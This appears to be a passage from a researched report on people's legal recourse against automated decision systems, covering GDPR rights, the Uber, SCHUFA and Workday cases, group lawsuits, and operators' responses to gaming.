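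The US Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, even if they aren't its customers. The civil-rights organisation NAACP gave xAI notice in June 2025. In July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. The permit set emission limits that neighbours could enforce, but it also legalised turbines that many of them wanted removed, and community groups appealed. Meanwhile, xAI installed turbines for its second data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, under a different regulator.

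Planning decisions can stop a project earlier, though not always permanently. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The developer kept the site, which remained outside the city limits, but responded to the objections by switching to a cooling system that uses much less water.

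That August, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a huge group of data centres in Prince William County because the county hadn't given the public proper notice of the hearings. St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres the same month. A moratorium gives a city time to write rules on noise, water and power, but a developer in a hurry can look for another town in the meantime.

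## What do rights over automated decisions give the person affected?

If Uber closes a driver's account in the European Union, the driver has some rights they can use without joining a group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, lets people ask an operator for the data it holds on them and for an explanation of certain decisions its software has made. In some cases, they can also have a human reconsider the decision.

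Only people whose personal data the operator uses have these rights. They include some people who never dealt with the operator directly, such as a borrower whom a credit agency has scored. Most residents of a town like Leonia don't have these rights, because Waze can send cars down a street without deciding anything about the people who live there.

### Asking for the data

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it is using their personal data and get a copy of that data. The organisation must also tell them why it uses the data, where it came from, who receives it and how long it will probably be kept. The request is normally free, and people don't have to give a reason for it. The organisation has a month to answer, or up to three months if the request is complex. Drivers used the British version of this right to get the trip records used in the Oxford study of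 Uber's pay.

If software alone makes important decisions about someone, Article 15 also requires the operator to disclose this and give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

Someone who gets no answer, or a poor one, can complain to the national data protection authority at no charge or take the operator to court. A non-profit organisation can do either on the person's behalf.

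### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This doesn't cover a dismissal if a manager seriously considers the software's advice before making the decision. Nor does it usually cover software choosing which shoe advert to show someone, because the effect is too small. The GDPR's examples of decisions that count are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

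An operator may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it and includes safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

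The exceptions can therefore change when a human gets involved. An online lender might argue that it can't offer instant loans without instant decisions. If a court agreed, software could refuse applicants straight away, and an employee would review a refusal only if the applicant objected.

### A score can be a decision

Many decisions involve two companies, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it, which could leave the affected person with nobody to question. In a case the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender turned down an applicant after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score, because it hadn't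 calculated it.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so an operator must comply even if nobody objects.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the customer. A vendor that scores job applicants could be in the same position as SCHUFA if employers nearly always follow its scores. But the applicant would need evidence of how employers use the scores, which is much harder to get than a copy of the score.

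### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile-phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated assessment. The court held that the agency had to explain, in a form the person could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to that person's data.

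Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that researchers on algorithmic recourse recommend. For instance, it would tell the loan applicant who fell six points short that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed nothing.

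Operators often reply that their methods are trade secrets. The court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. National law can't make secrecy override that right automatically. This is better for the person than a flat refusal, but they may have to wait for a ruling before seeing anything.

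National courts have started to apply these principles. In November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting the site.

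### Drivers take Uber and Ola to court

Drivers from Britain and Portugal tested these rights against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, in the Netherlands, where both companies had their European base. Their union and Worker Info Exchange supported them. Some drivers wanted data about how the apps allocated work and set pay. Others wanted to know why Uber had dismissed them for alleged fraud.

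A lower court rejected most of the drivers' claims in 2021, partly because it accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed the dismissals. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed that ruling in April 2023. Uber's reviewers worked in Kraków, and the company had not heard the drivers' side before dismissing them. The judges concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

The judges ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate trips and set pay, and Ola to explain its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". They rejected the companies' trade-secret arguments and the claim that drivers were abusing their right to data by using it to organise.

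Winning their case did not immediately get two Uber drivers an explanation of their automated dismissals. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber still hadn't properly explained the decisions and ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). At that daily rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of penalties.

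This was a substantial remedy for two people, but they had a union's help through years of litigation that few dismissed drivers could manage alone.

### The €825 million fine

The Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io helped French Uber drivers request data about the decisions affecting their work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights organisation, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 of these drivers. CNIL passed the investigation to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

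The complaint led to three fines. The AP fined Uber €10 million in 2023, partly for making it needlessly complicated for drivers to get their data, as Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports. It fined Uber another €290 million in 2024 for unlawfully sending drivers' data outside the EU, and €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions.

The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the software closed the account permanently. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions and has since stopped the violations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".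 The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next, they no longer had any income through Uber."

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares, were usually brief and that drivers could dispute them. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

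That number covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and the AP hasn't published the total number of drivers the software suspended. The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025. The law allows a fine of up to 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed about 1.85%.

The two sides also disagree about what happened. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. But The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. The discrepancy between Uber's statements may come from a journalist's paraphrase, but it matters because permanent closures are the most serious part of the case.

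Uber may never pay the full amount. PPC Land reports that Uber is still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. It also cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies.

Even if the fine stands, the money goes to the Dutch state. PersonalData.io is preparing a separate lawsuit seeking compensation for drivers. A driver suspended by the software in 2018 had waited eight years by the time of the fine and still had to go to court to recover any lost income.

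### Human review in name only

Article 22 of the GDPR gives operators an incentive to add a human reviewer who approves whatever the software decides. If that reviewer counts as a real decision-maker, the prohibition on solely automated decisions no longer applies, and the person affected is no longer guaranteed an explanation of the software's logic.

Suppose an employee has to review 240 flagged driver accounts in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. If the software is wrong about 5% of them, 12 drivers have done nothing to deserve suspension. The reviewer sees the software's flag first and may have no time to call the driver. If the reviewer approves all 240 suspensions, those 12 drivers are no better off than they would be without human review.

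In draft guidance from March 2025, the AP proposed that a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. This is a sensible test, but a driver can't easily apply it from outside. If a reviewer rarely overrules the software, the review may be a formality, or the software may rarely be wrong. To tell which, someone needs to know how long reviews take, what evidence the reviewer sees and how often the original decisions were mistaken, and the operator has all those records.

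People also have to know they can ask for a human. A survey the AP published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had this right.

### Stronger rights for app workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses several of these weaknesses for people who work through apps. Its rules on automated decisions protect the genuinely self-employed as well as employees, so a courier doesn't have to settle whether they are an employee before relying on them.

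| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those software makes alone, if the effects are significant | Those software makes or supports |
| Who closes an account | Software may, if an exception applies | A human must |
| Explanation | When the person asks | In writing, by the day the closure takes effect |
| Time to answer a challenge | One month, or up to three if complex | Two weeks |

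The directive entitles workers to an explanation whether software makes a decision or merely "supports" it, which removes much of the incentive for platforms to add a token reviewer. It also requires platforms to give reviewers the training and authority to overrule the software, and protects reviewers from dismissal for doing so. If a decision violated a worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation.

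Some of the directive's rules apply to the whole system. Platforms have to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If they find that decisions have violated workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent it from happening again, which may include changing the software or switching it off. They also must not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action.

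For now, most app workers can't rely on these rules, because only four of the 27 member states met the December 2026 deadline for putting them into national law. In the other 23, the GDPR still matters most.

### Proposals to loosen the GDPR

The GDPR's rules may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's technology laws. It would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which software may make them. It would also widen the contract exception, so that an operator could call an automated decision "necessary" even if a human could have made it.

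Under that wording, Uber could more easily have argued that it needed automatic deactivation to run its contracts with drivers. The drivers could still have asked for human intervention afterwards, but their income would already have stopped.

National governments have shifted their position on this change. An early compromise left Article 22 unchanged, which EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), reopened the article. It appears to keep the wording as a right but include the wider contract exception.

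As of early December 2026, Article 22 hasn't changed. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February.

A less noticeable part of the Commission's package could matter more to drivers because it would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A driver who requests trip records to challenge low pay has such a purpose, though a court might not call it abuse. The early compromise would allow refusal only if the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention. EDRi wants the law to state that a broad or exploratory request isn't abusive in itself, because people can't know in advance what an organisation holds.

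Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute also concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The institute has a stake in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. In Amsterdam, Uber and Ola made a similar argument about abuse and lost under the current wording.

### A patchwork in the United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of GDPR Articles 15 and 22, so people's rights depend on the type of decision and the state they live in. Credit is one of the better-protected areas, where people can see their credit reports and dispute errors, and a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. These rules may give applicants a clearer explanation than many Europeans receive, but they don't include a right to have a human decide.

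A driver who loses an account has no comparable federal right. Washington State gives drivers a right to appeal, but drivers in many other states depend on the company's own process.

California adopted broader rules in 2025, which businesses must comply with from January 2027. The rules require larger businesses to notify people before using automated technology for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. People can ask how the technology worked in their case and can often opt out, although a business may offer an appeal to a human instead. As in the AP's draft, a reviewer counts only if they understand the software's output and have the authority to change the decision.

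### A fair hearing under the same rule

Human review can correct a mistake without changing the rule that produced the decision. Suppose an app closes any account with an average rating below 4.6, and a driver falls to 4.5 because a few passengers blamed the driver for traffic. A careful reviewer could remove those ratings and restore the account. Another driver might also have a 4.5 because passengers give lower scores to people with a foreign accent. A reviewer could find that every one of those ratings is genuine, close the account, and still comply with Article 22.

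Article 22 mostly governs who makes the decision and how the person can challenge it. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may make the rule itself unlawful, but to use them the second driver would need evidence about many drivers' ratings, which a single data request wouldn't provide.

The same limit applies to pay. The 2023 judgment requires Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data to set pay, and a driver can use the explanation to spot an error or decide which trips to accept. The judgment doesn't require Uber to pay more or to stop adjusting fares for profit, so drivers turned to a group claim over pay in 2026.

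## When do group lawsuits change a system?

The Uber drivers' pay claim reached the Amsterdam District Court in September 2026. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange International, a foundation linked to the non-profit that gathered trip records for the Oxford study, wants compensation for drivers and an order to stop the harm. A successful claim would pay the drivers themselves, unlike the €825 million fine over automated dismissals.

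Few drivers could bring such a case alone. Oxera, an economics consultancy that the foundation hired, estimates that dynamic pay has cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. That is a serious loss for a driver, but suing Uber and analysing the records needed to prove the loss would cost far more.

Group lawsuits take three main forms. In an opt-out action, such as an American class action for damages, the result binds everyone who fits the group's definition unless they ask to leave. In an opt-in action, the result binds only people who sign up. In a representative action, an organisation sues on other people's behalf. Dutch law combines all three. An organisation brings the claim, people living in the Netherlands are normally included unless they opt out, and people abroad normally have to opt in.

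It isn't yet clear how many drivers the Uber claim will cover. Richardson lists seven countries: the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. The foundation's sign-up page, Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, is open to anyone who has driven for Uber since November 2020 in the UK, the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, 31 countries in all. Both lists may be right, since an organisation can collect names in more countries than it represents in its first filing.

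Any group suit must establish four things to change a system. The members must have suffered the same kind of harm, and a common feature of the system must have caused it. The defendant must be legally responsible for that feature. The court must be able to order a change to the design as well as payment for past losses. Five recent cases have reached very different stages.

| Case | Harm | Feature blamed | Defendant | Result by December 2026 |
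|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobley v. Workday (US) | Unfair treatment of applicants who are over 40, Black, female or disabled | AI tools that score and sort applications | Vendor to employers | No trial yet |
| Los Angeles social media trial (US) | Damage to a young user's mental health | Endless feeds and autoplay | Operators (Meta and YouTube) | $6 million verdict, under appeal |
| Uber dynamic-pay claim (Netherlands) | Lower and less predictable pay | Software that sets pay and allocates trips | Operator | Newly filed |
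| Bits of Freedom v. Meta (Netherlands) | Users can't easily keep a feed that doesn't profile them | Feed settings | Operator | Order to change the settings |
| Louis v. SafeRent (US) | Lower scores for Black and Hispanic tenants with housing vouchers | Tenant-scoring formula | Vendor to landlords | Settlement with payments and changes to scoring |

The Los Angeles case was one woman's lawsuit rather than a group action, but thousands of people have filed similar suits, and an early verdict helps both sides judge what the rest are worth.

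### A hundred rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software and getting none. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that Mobley's CV could have indicated his race to the software because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

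A record like Mobley's is suspicious but proves little by itself. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that same chance, a person who applied 100 times would get no offers about once in 2,700 tries. But among a million people who each applied 100 times, nearly 400 would get no offers by luck alone.

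The case therefore depends on a pattern across many applicants. Its legal basis is disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. The plaintiffs have to show a significant difference in outcomes, identify a practice, and show that it caused the difference. They don't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, and the judge rejected their claim that it did.

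In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to sue Workday together under the federal age-discrimination law. Applicants must opt in to the case, and more than 15,000 have. Workday had warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. If only ten million were eligible, 15,000 would be about one in 670.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) is useful to people who want to change a system rather than be paid for a past loss. Judge Lin held that applicants who want the practice stopped need to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again, not that they would have got the job. Those who want damages may have to prove more about their qualifications. Lin suggested that a trial could first decide whether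 the system is unlawful and should change, then work out what each person is owed.

The age claim has a separate legal weakness. Two federal appeals courts, in 2016 and 2019, held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. Those rulings don't bind courts in California, and Judge Lin has let the claim proceed, but a higher court could end it.

### One system or thousands of settings?

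Lin approved the group because its members had plausibly alleged a single policy, Workday's use of AI to recommend some applicants over others. One Workday tool compares an applicant's skills with the job advert and gives the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the two sides to work out which of these counts as a recommendation. The group excludes people whom an employer rejected using only criteria the employer chose. Lin reasoned that in those cases Workday's software would be no different from a spreadsheet.

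This approval was provisional and only meant that eligible people would receive notice of the case. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reverse it and opposed the plaintiffs' request for opt-out classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

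Differences between customers can greatly affect the statistics. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and it recommends older and younger applicants at the same rate within each company.

| | Applicants over 40 recommended | Younger applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| Employer B | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Both together | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

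The combined figures make the tool look heavily biased only because older people apply mostly to the employer that recommends few applicants. The plaintiffs can avoid this error by comparing people who applied for the same job and then combining the results.

Combined figures can also hide discrimination. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

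Variation between a vendor's customers isn't enough to defeat a group suit, at least at an early stage. Lin pointed to a case about promotions at the retailer Costco, which had argued that some of its regions showed no discrimination against women. That court accepted a nationwide analysis because Costco's promotion practices came from top management. Lin thought the same reasoning could apply to Workday's AI, but left Workday free to show later that its tools don't work as one system.

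Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' written statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the people who gave statements aren't a random sample and most applications fail with or without AI. If a tool lowered someone's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, nearly all of their applications would still end in rejection or silence.

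A more serious problem is that, according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because their data don't include it. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the age claim lacks evidence of a common harm, and the number of settings in the software would hardly matter. The court hasn't ruled on these arguments, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members will have to pursue their claims one by one.

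Meta makes a similar argument about users. It responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. Everyone who uses Instagram may get the same endless feed, but each has a different family, school and medical history. This is probably why such claims proceed as thousands of separate lawsuits. The Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman, identified as Kaley, and made no finding about anyone else.

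The Uber claim falls in between. Worker Info Exchange International alleges that software sets the pay for all affected drivers in real time, using factors they can't see, and that one Dutch company is responsible for their data. But some drivers in the Oxford study earned more after the change, and others may have lost pay because Uber recruited more drivers. Uber will presumably raise both points when the court considers the estimates by Oxera, a consultancy working for the other side.

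Uber has publicly defended the scheme by saying that it matches drivers to passenger demand better and that Uber's average share of fares has remained stable. Neither point directly answers the legal claim that the system makes significant decisions about drivers in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Amsterdam appeal court ordered an explanation of pay in 2023, which should help the drivers, but it didn't decide whether the pay system was unlawful.

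### Suing the company that didn't decide

Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains why the court let the plaintiffs' claims proceed despite this defence. The court rejected their first theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday might be an employer's "agent", since customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

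Workday's marketing helped the plaintiffs. The company told the court that it didn't recommend or screen out anyone, but its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Advertising that software will choose good candidates makes it harder for a vendor to deny in court that it has a part in the choice.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed, although many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, trains and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, rejecting Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable where its customers weren't, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. But she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it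 without permission.

These rulings let the case continue, but no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday says its technology evaluates only job qualifications and that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups.

SafeRent scores prospective tenants for American landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had good references from a previous landlord and a housing voucher that would have paid part of her rent. A building turned her down after SafeRent gave her a low score, and the management company told her it couldn't override the result. The lawsuit alleged that the formula relied on credit history, which has little to do with rent, and ignored the voucher's value. SafeRent replied, much as Workday did, that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed.

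Suing a vendor is attractive because one order can affect all its customers. If Mobley sued a single employer and won, that employer might switch off the tool, but the others could keep using it.

Meta and YouTube run their own systems, so they can't blame a customer. Their main legal defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. So Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features the companies had designed, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. During the five-week trial, the companies repeatedly objected that the evidence was straying into content. YouTube also denies being a social media platform (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

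The distinction between design and content will probably matter on appeal. An endless feed keeps people scrolling partly because of what is in it. If the judges decide that design and content can't be separated, many of the other lawsuits could fail.

### Contracts that forbid group suits

Many American companies put an arbitration clause in their terms, which requires people to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and usually stops them from joining a group case. The US Supreme Court upheld such clauses for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018.

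Arbitration clauses can greatly shrink a group lawsuit. A class of about 240,000 Uber drivers in California claimed to be employees, but the Ninth Circuit broke up the class in 2018 because most of the drivers had accepted an arbitration clause. In 2019 Uber settled with roughly 13,600 drivers for $20 million.

Workers have sometimes used these arbitration clauses against the company. More than 5,000 DoorDash couriers filed individual arbitration claims at about the same time, and the company's share of the fees came to roughly $1,900 per claim. DoorDash tried to avoid paying, but in 2020 a judge ordered it to arbitrate, which meant paying about $9.5 million in fees before an arbitrator considered any claim. Fees this large give a company a strong reason to settle. But each arbitrator decides only one person's case, so arbitration is a poor way to get a ruling on the whole algorithm.

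An arbitration clause also fails if people never properly agreed to it. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to send a subscription dispute with xAI to arbitration because the notice on the company's sign-up page wasn't conspicuous enough. Job applicants and tenants may have an advantage, since a vendor that deals only with employers or landlords often has no contract with the people it scores.

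### Who pays, and for how long

An outside funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the Worker Info Exchange International foundation's case against Uber, and drivers owe nothing if they lose. If they win, the foundation will ask the court to make Uber cover the costs and the funder's success fee. If that fails, the fee could be up to 25% of a driver's compensation, or 22.5% for union members. A driver awarded £5,300 could lose £1,325 to the fee, and the litigation costs would also come out of the compensation.

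The funder's fee seems reasonable for a case that drivers couldn't otherwise bring. But the fee comes out of compensation, so the funder has less reason to insist on a change to the pay algorithm if Uber offers a large sum instead.

A lack of resources nearly derailed the Workday case. In January 2026, a week before a major deadline, Mobley's lawyers asked for another six months. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October but hadn't demanded evidence from any of them, and they appeared not to have downloaded whole batches of documents. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel*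 (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed this and said the AARP Foundation, a charity for older Americans, was among those in talks to join them.

The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026, eight months after the January deadline, which the court had already extended once. By the hearing in March 2027, the case will be four years old, and the judge will still be deciding who can sue together.

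Delay is especially harmful when a lawsuit concerns an optimized system. The proposed classes cover six years, during which Workday and its customers could change the tools many times. The defendant can cite each new version as another difference, and an order against an old version may be useless by the time a court issues it.

### What has changed so far

The quickest of the five cases produced the clearest order. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organisation, sued Meta in fast-track proceedings before the general election of October 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and forbids designs that manipulate people's choices. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps kept switching users back to the profiled one.

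On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ordered Meta to make the choice easy for Dutch users to reach and to preserve it when they closed the app. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta appealed. It said that it had already changed its services to comply with the Act and that European regulators, rather than national courts, should enforce the Act.

The organisation had an easier task than Mobley because every Dutch user faced the same settings and nobody had to prove a personal loss. The judge could also describe the remedy in a sentence. But the order was provisional, and it didn't change how Meta ranks posts. People who never change the setting still get the profiled feed.

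SafeRent's settlement, which a court approved in November 2024, required deeper changes to the product. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees. For five years, it also cannot give landlords a score for applicants with housing vouchers unless an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated the score for those applicants. This restriction applies across the United States, although the people who received money lived in Massachusetts.

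SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing and maintained that its scores were lawful, so no court decided whether they discriminated. Its settlement, like RealPage's, covered technical details that a jury's award can't. But landlords can still read an applicant's credit report and reject them for the same reasons as before. Only a comparison of voucher holders' acceptance rates before and after the settlement would show whether it got more of them into homes.

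The Los Angeles verdict, by contrast, has so far produced only an award of money, and Kaley may never receive it. In March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and both companies appealed in July. The verdict does not require them to remove autoplay or end the feed.

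The verdict could still influence the design indirectly. Six million dollars is trivial to Meta and Google, but a thousand similar verdicts would cost $6 billion. TikTok and Snap, which Kaley had also sued, settled for undisclosed sums before the trial. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in the state's case over harm to children. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. At some point, changing a feature may become cheaper than defending it, but the companies can also settle each claim and keep the feature.

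Mobley and the Uber drivers are both asking for system changes, but neither has won any. The drivers want the court to make Uber pay fairly and show how it calculates pay. They also want compensation for Uber's unlawful transfer of their data to the United States, for which the Dutch regulator has already fined the company. This claim may be the easiest to prove for all the drivers at once, because it doesn't depend on what each one earned. But the unlawful transfers ended in September 2023, so winning only this claim would bring drivers some money without changing the pay algorithm.

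## How do operators respond, and do protections last?

Uber can rewrite its pay software many times before a Dutch court rules on it, and operators can respond just as quickly when people protect themselves. A method that works today may fail as soon as the operator notices it, and the operator's response can also affect people who never used the method.

| Operator's response | What it can defeat | What it costs |
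|---|---|---|
| Retrain, or switch to a newer model | Image cloaks designed for older models | Computing time, and a risk of learning signals that groups have planted in the new data |
| Filter out unusual data | Rare signals, false clicks on adverts | Some honest but unusual data |
| Harden the decision rule | Scores that people have raised artificially | Some qualified people give up |
| Change the interface | Fake locations, false delivery reports | Extra steps for everyone |
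| Ban accounts | Most methods that need an account | Lost workers or customers, including some who did nothing wrong |
| Concede | Strikes and public campaigns | Money or control |

An operator can also do nothing, which makes sense if stopping a method would cost more than the method does.

### An attic full of unread books

Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But parents who find out can fill the attic with books nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce the theory of decision rules for people who change their features in response to the rule.

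They describe a game with two moves. The operator publishes a rule, and then each applicant decides whether to change anything. An applicant with features x chooses the new features x′ that maximise

v × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts x′ and 0 if it doesn't, v is the value of acceptance, and c is the cost of changing from x to x′. The operator anticipates these changes and looks for the rule that still sorts people correctly by their original features.

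Suppose a score of 50 or more marks a qualified person, acceptance is worth 10, and each extra point costs 1. If the pass mark is 50, anyone who scores from 40 to 49 will pay to reach it, assuming that people who would break even go ahead. To keep out those below 50, the operator raises the pass mark to 60. Someone at 49 would now have to pay 11 for something worth 10, so they don't bother.

The operator now accepts the right people, but many of them have to spend resources on extra points that don't show they are qualified. A qualified person with a score of 52 has to spend 8 to pass, which leaves a gain of only 2.

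The higher pass mark works this well only if gaining a point takes everyone the same effort. A qualified person at 52 who needs 2 units of effort per point would need 16 units to pass, so they give up. An unqualified person at 45 who needs only 0.5 units per point can pass with 7.5. Raising the pass mark most hurts people who find it hard to change, and it may not keep out unqualified people who can change easily.

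An operator could keep its rule secret instead. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a reliable defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who estimate a hidden rule from examples and respond to that estimate. A coaching company with thousands of past clients would presumably estimate the rule better than a first-time applicant.

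Some rules do need to be harder to game, and few people would object when the rule filters spam. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it classified posts more accurately than a standard method even when there was only a little gaming. However, the method relies on gaming having a convenient kind of cost, such as the price of extra books. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that finding the best rule is computationally intractable for costs in general. Many operators therefore probably adjust their rules by trial and error.

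### What a higher bar costs qualified people

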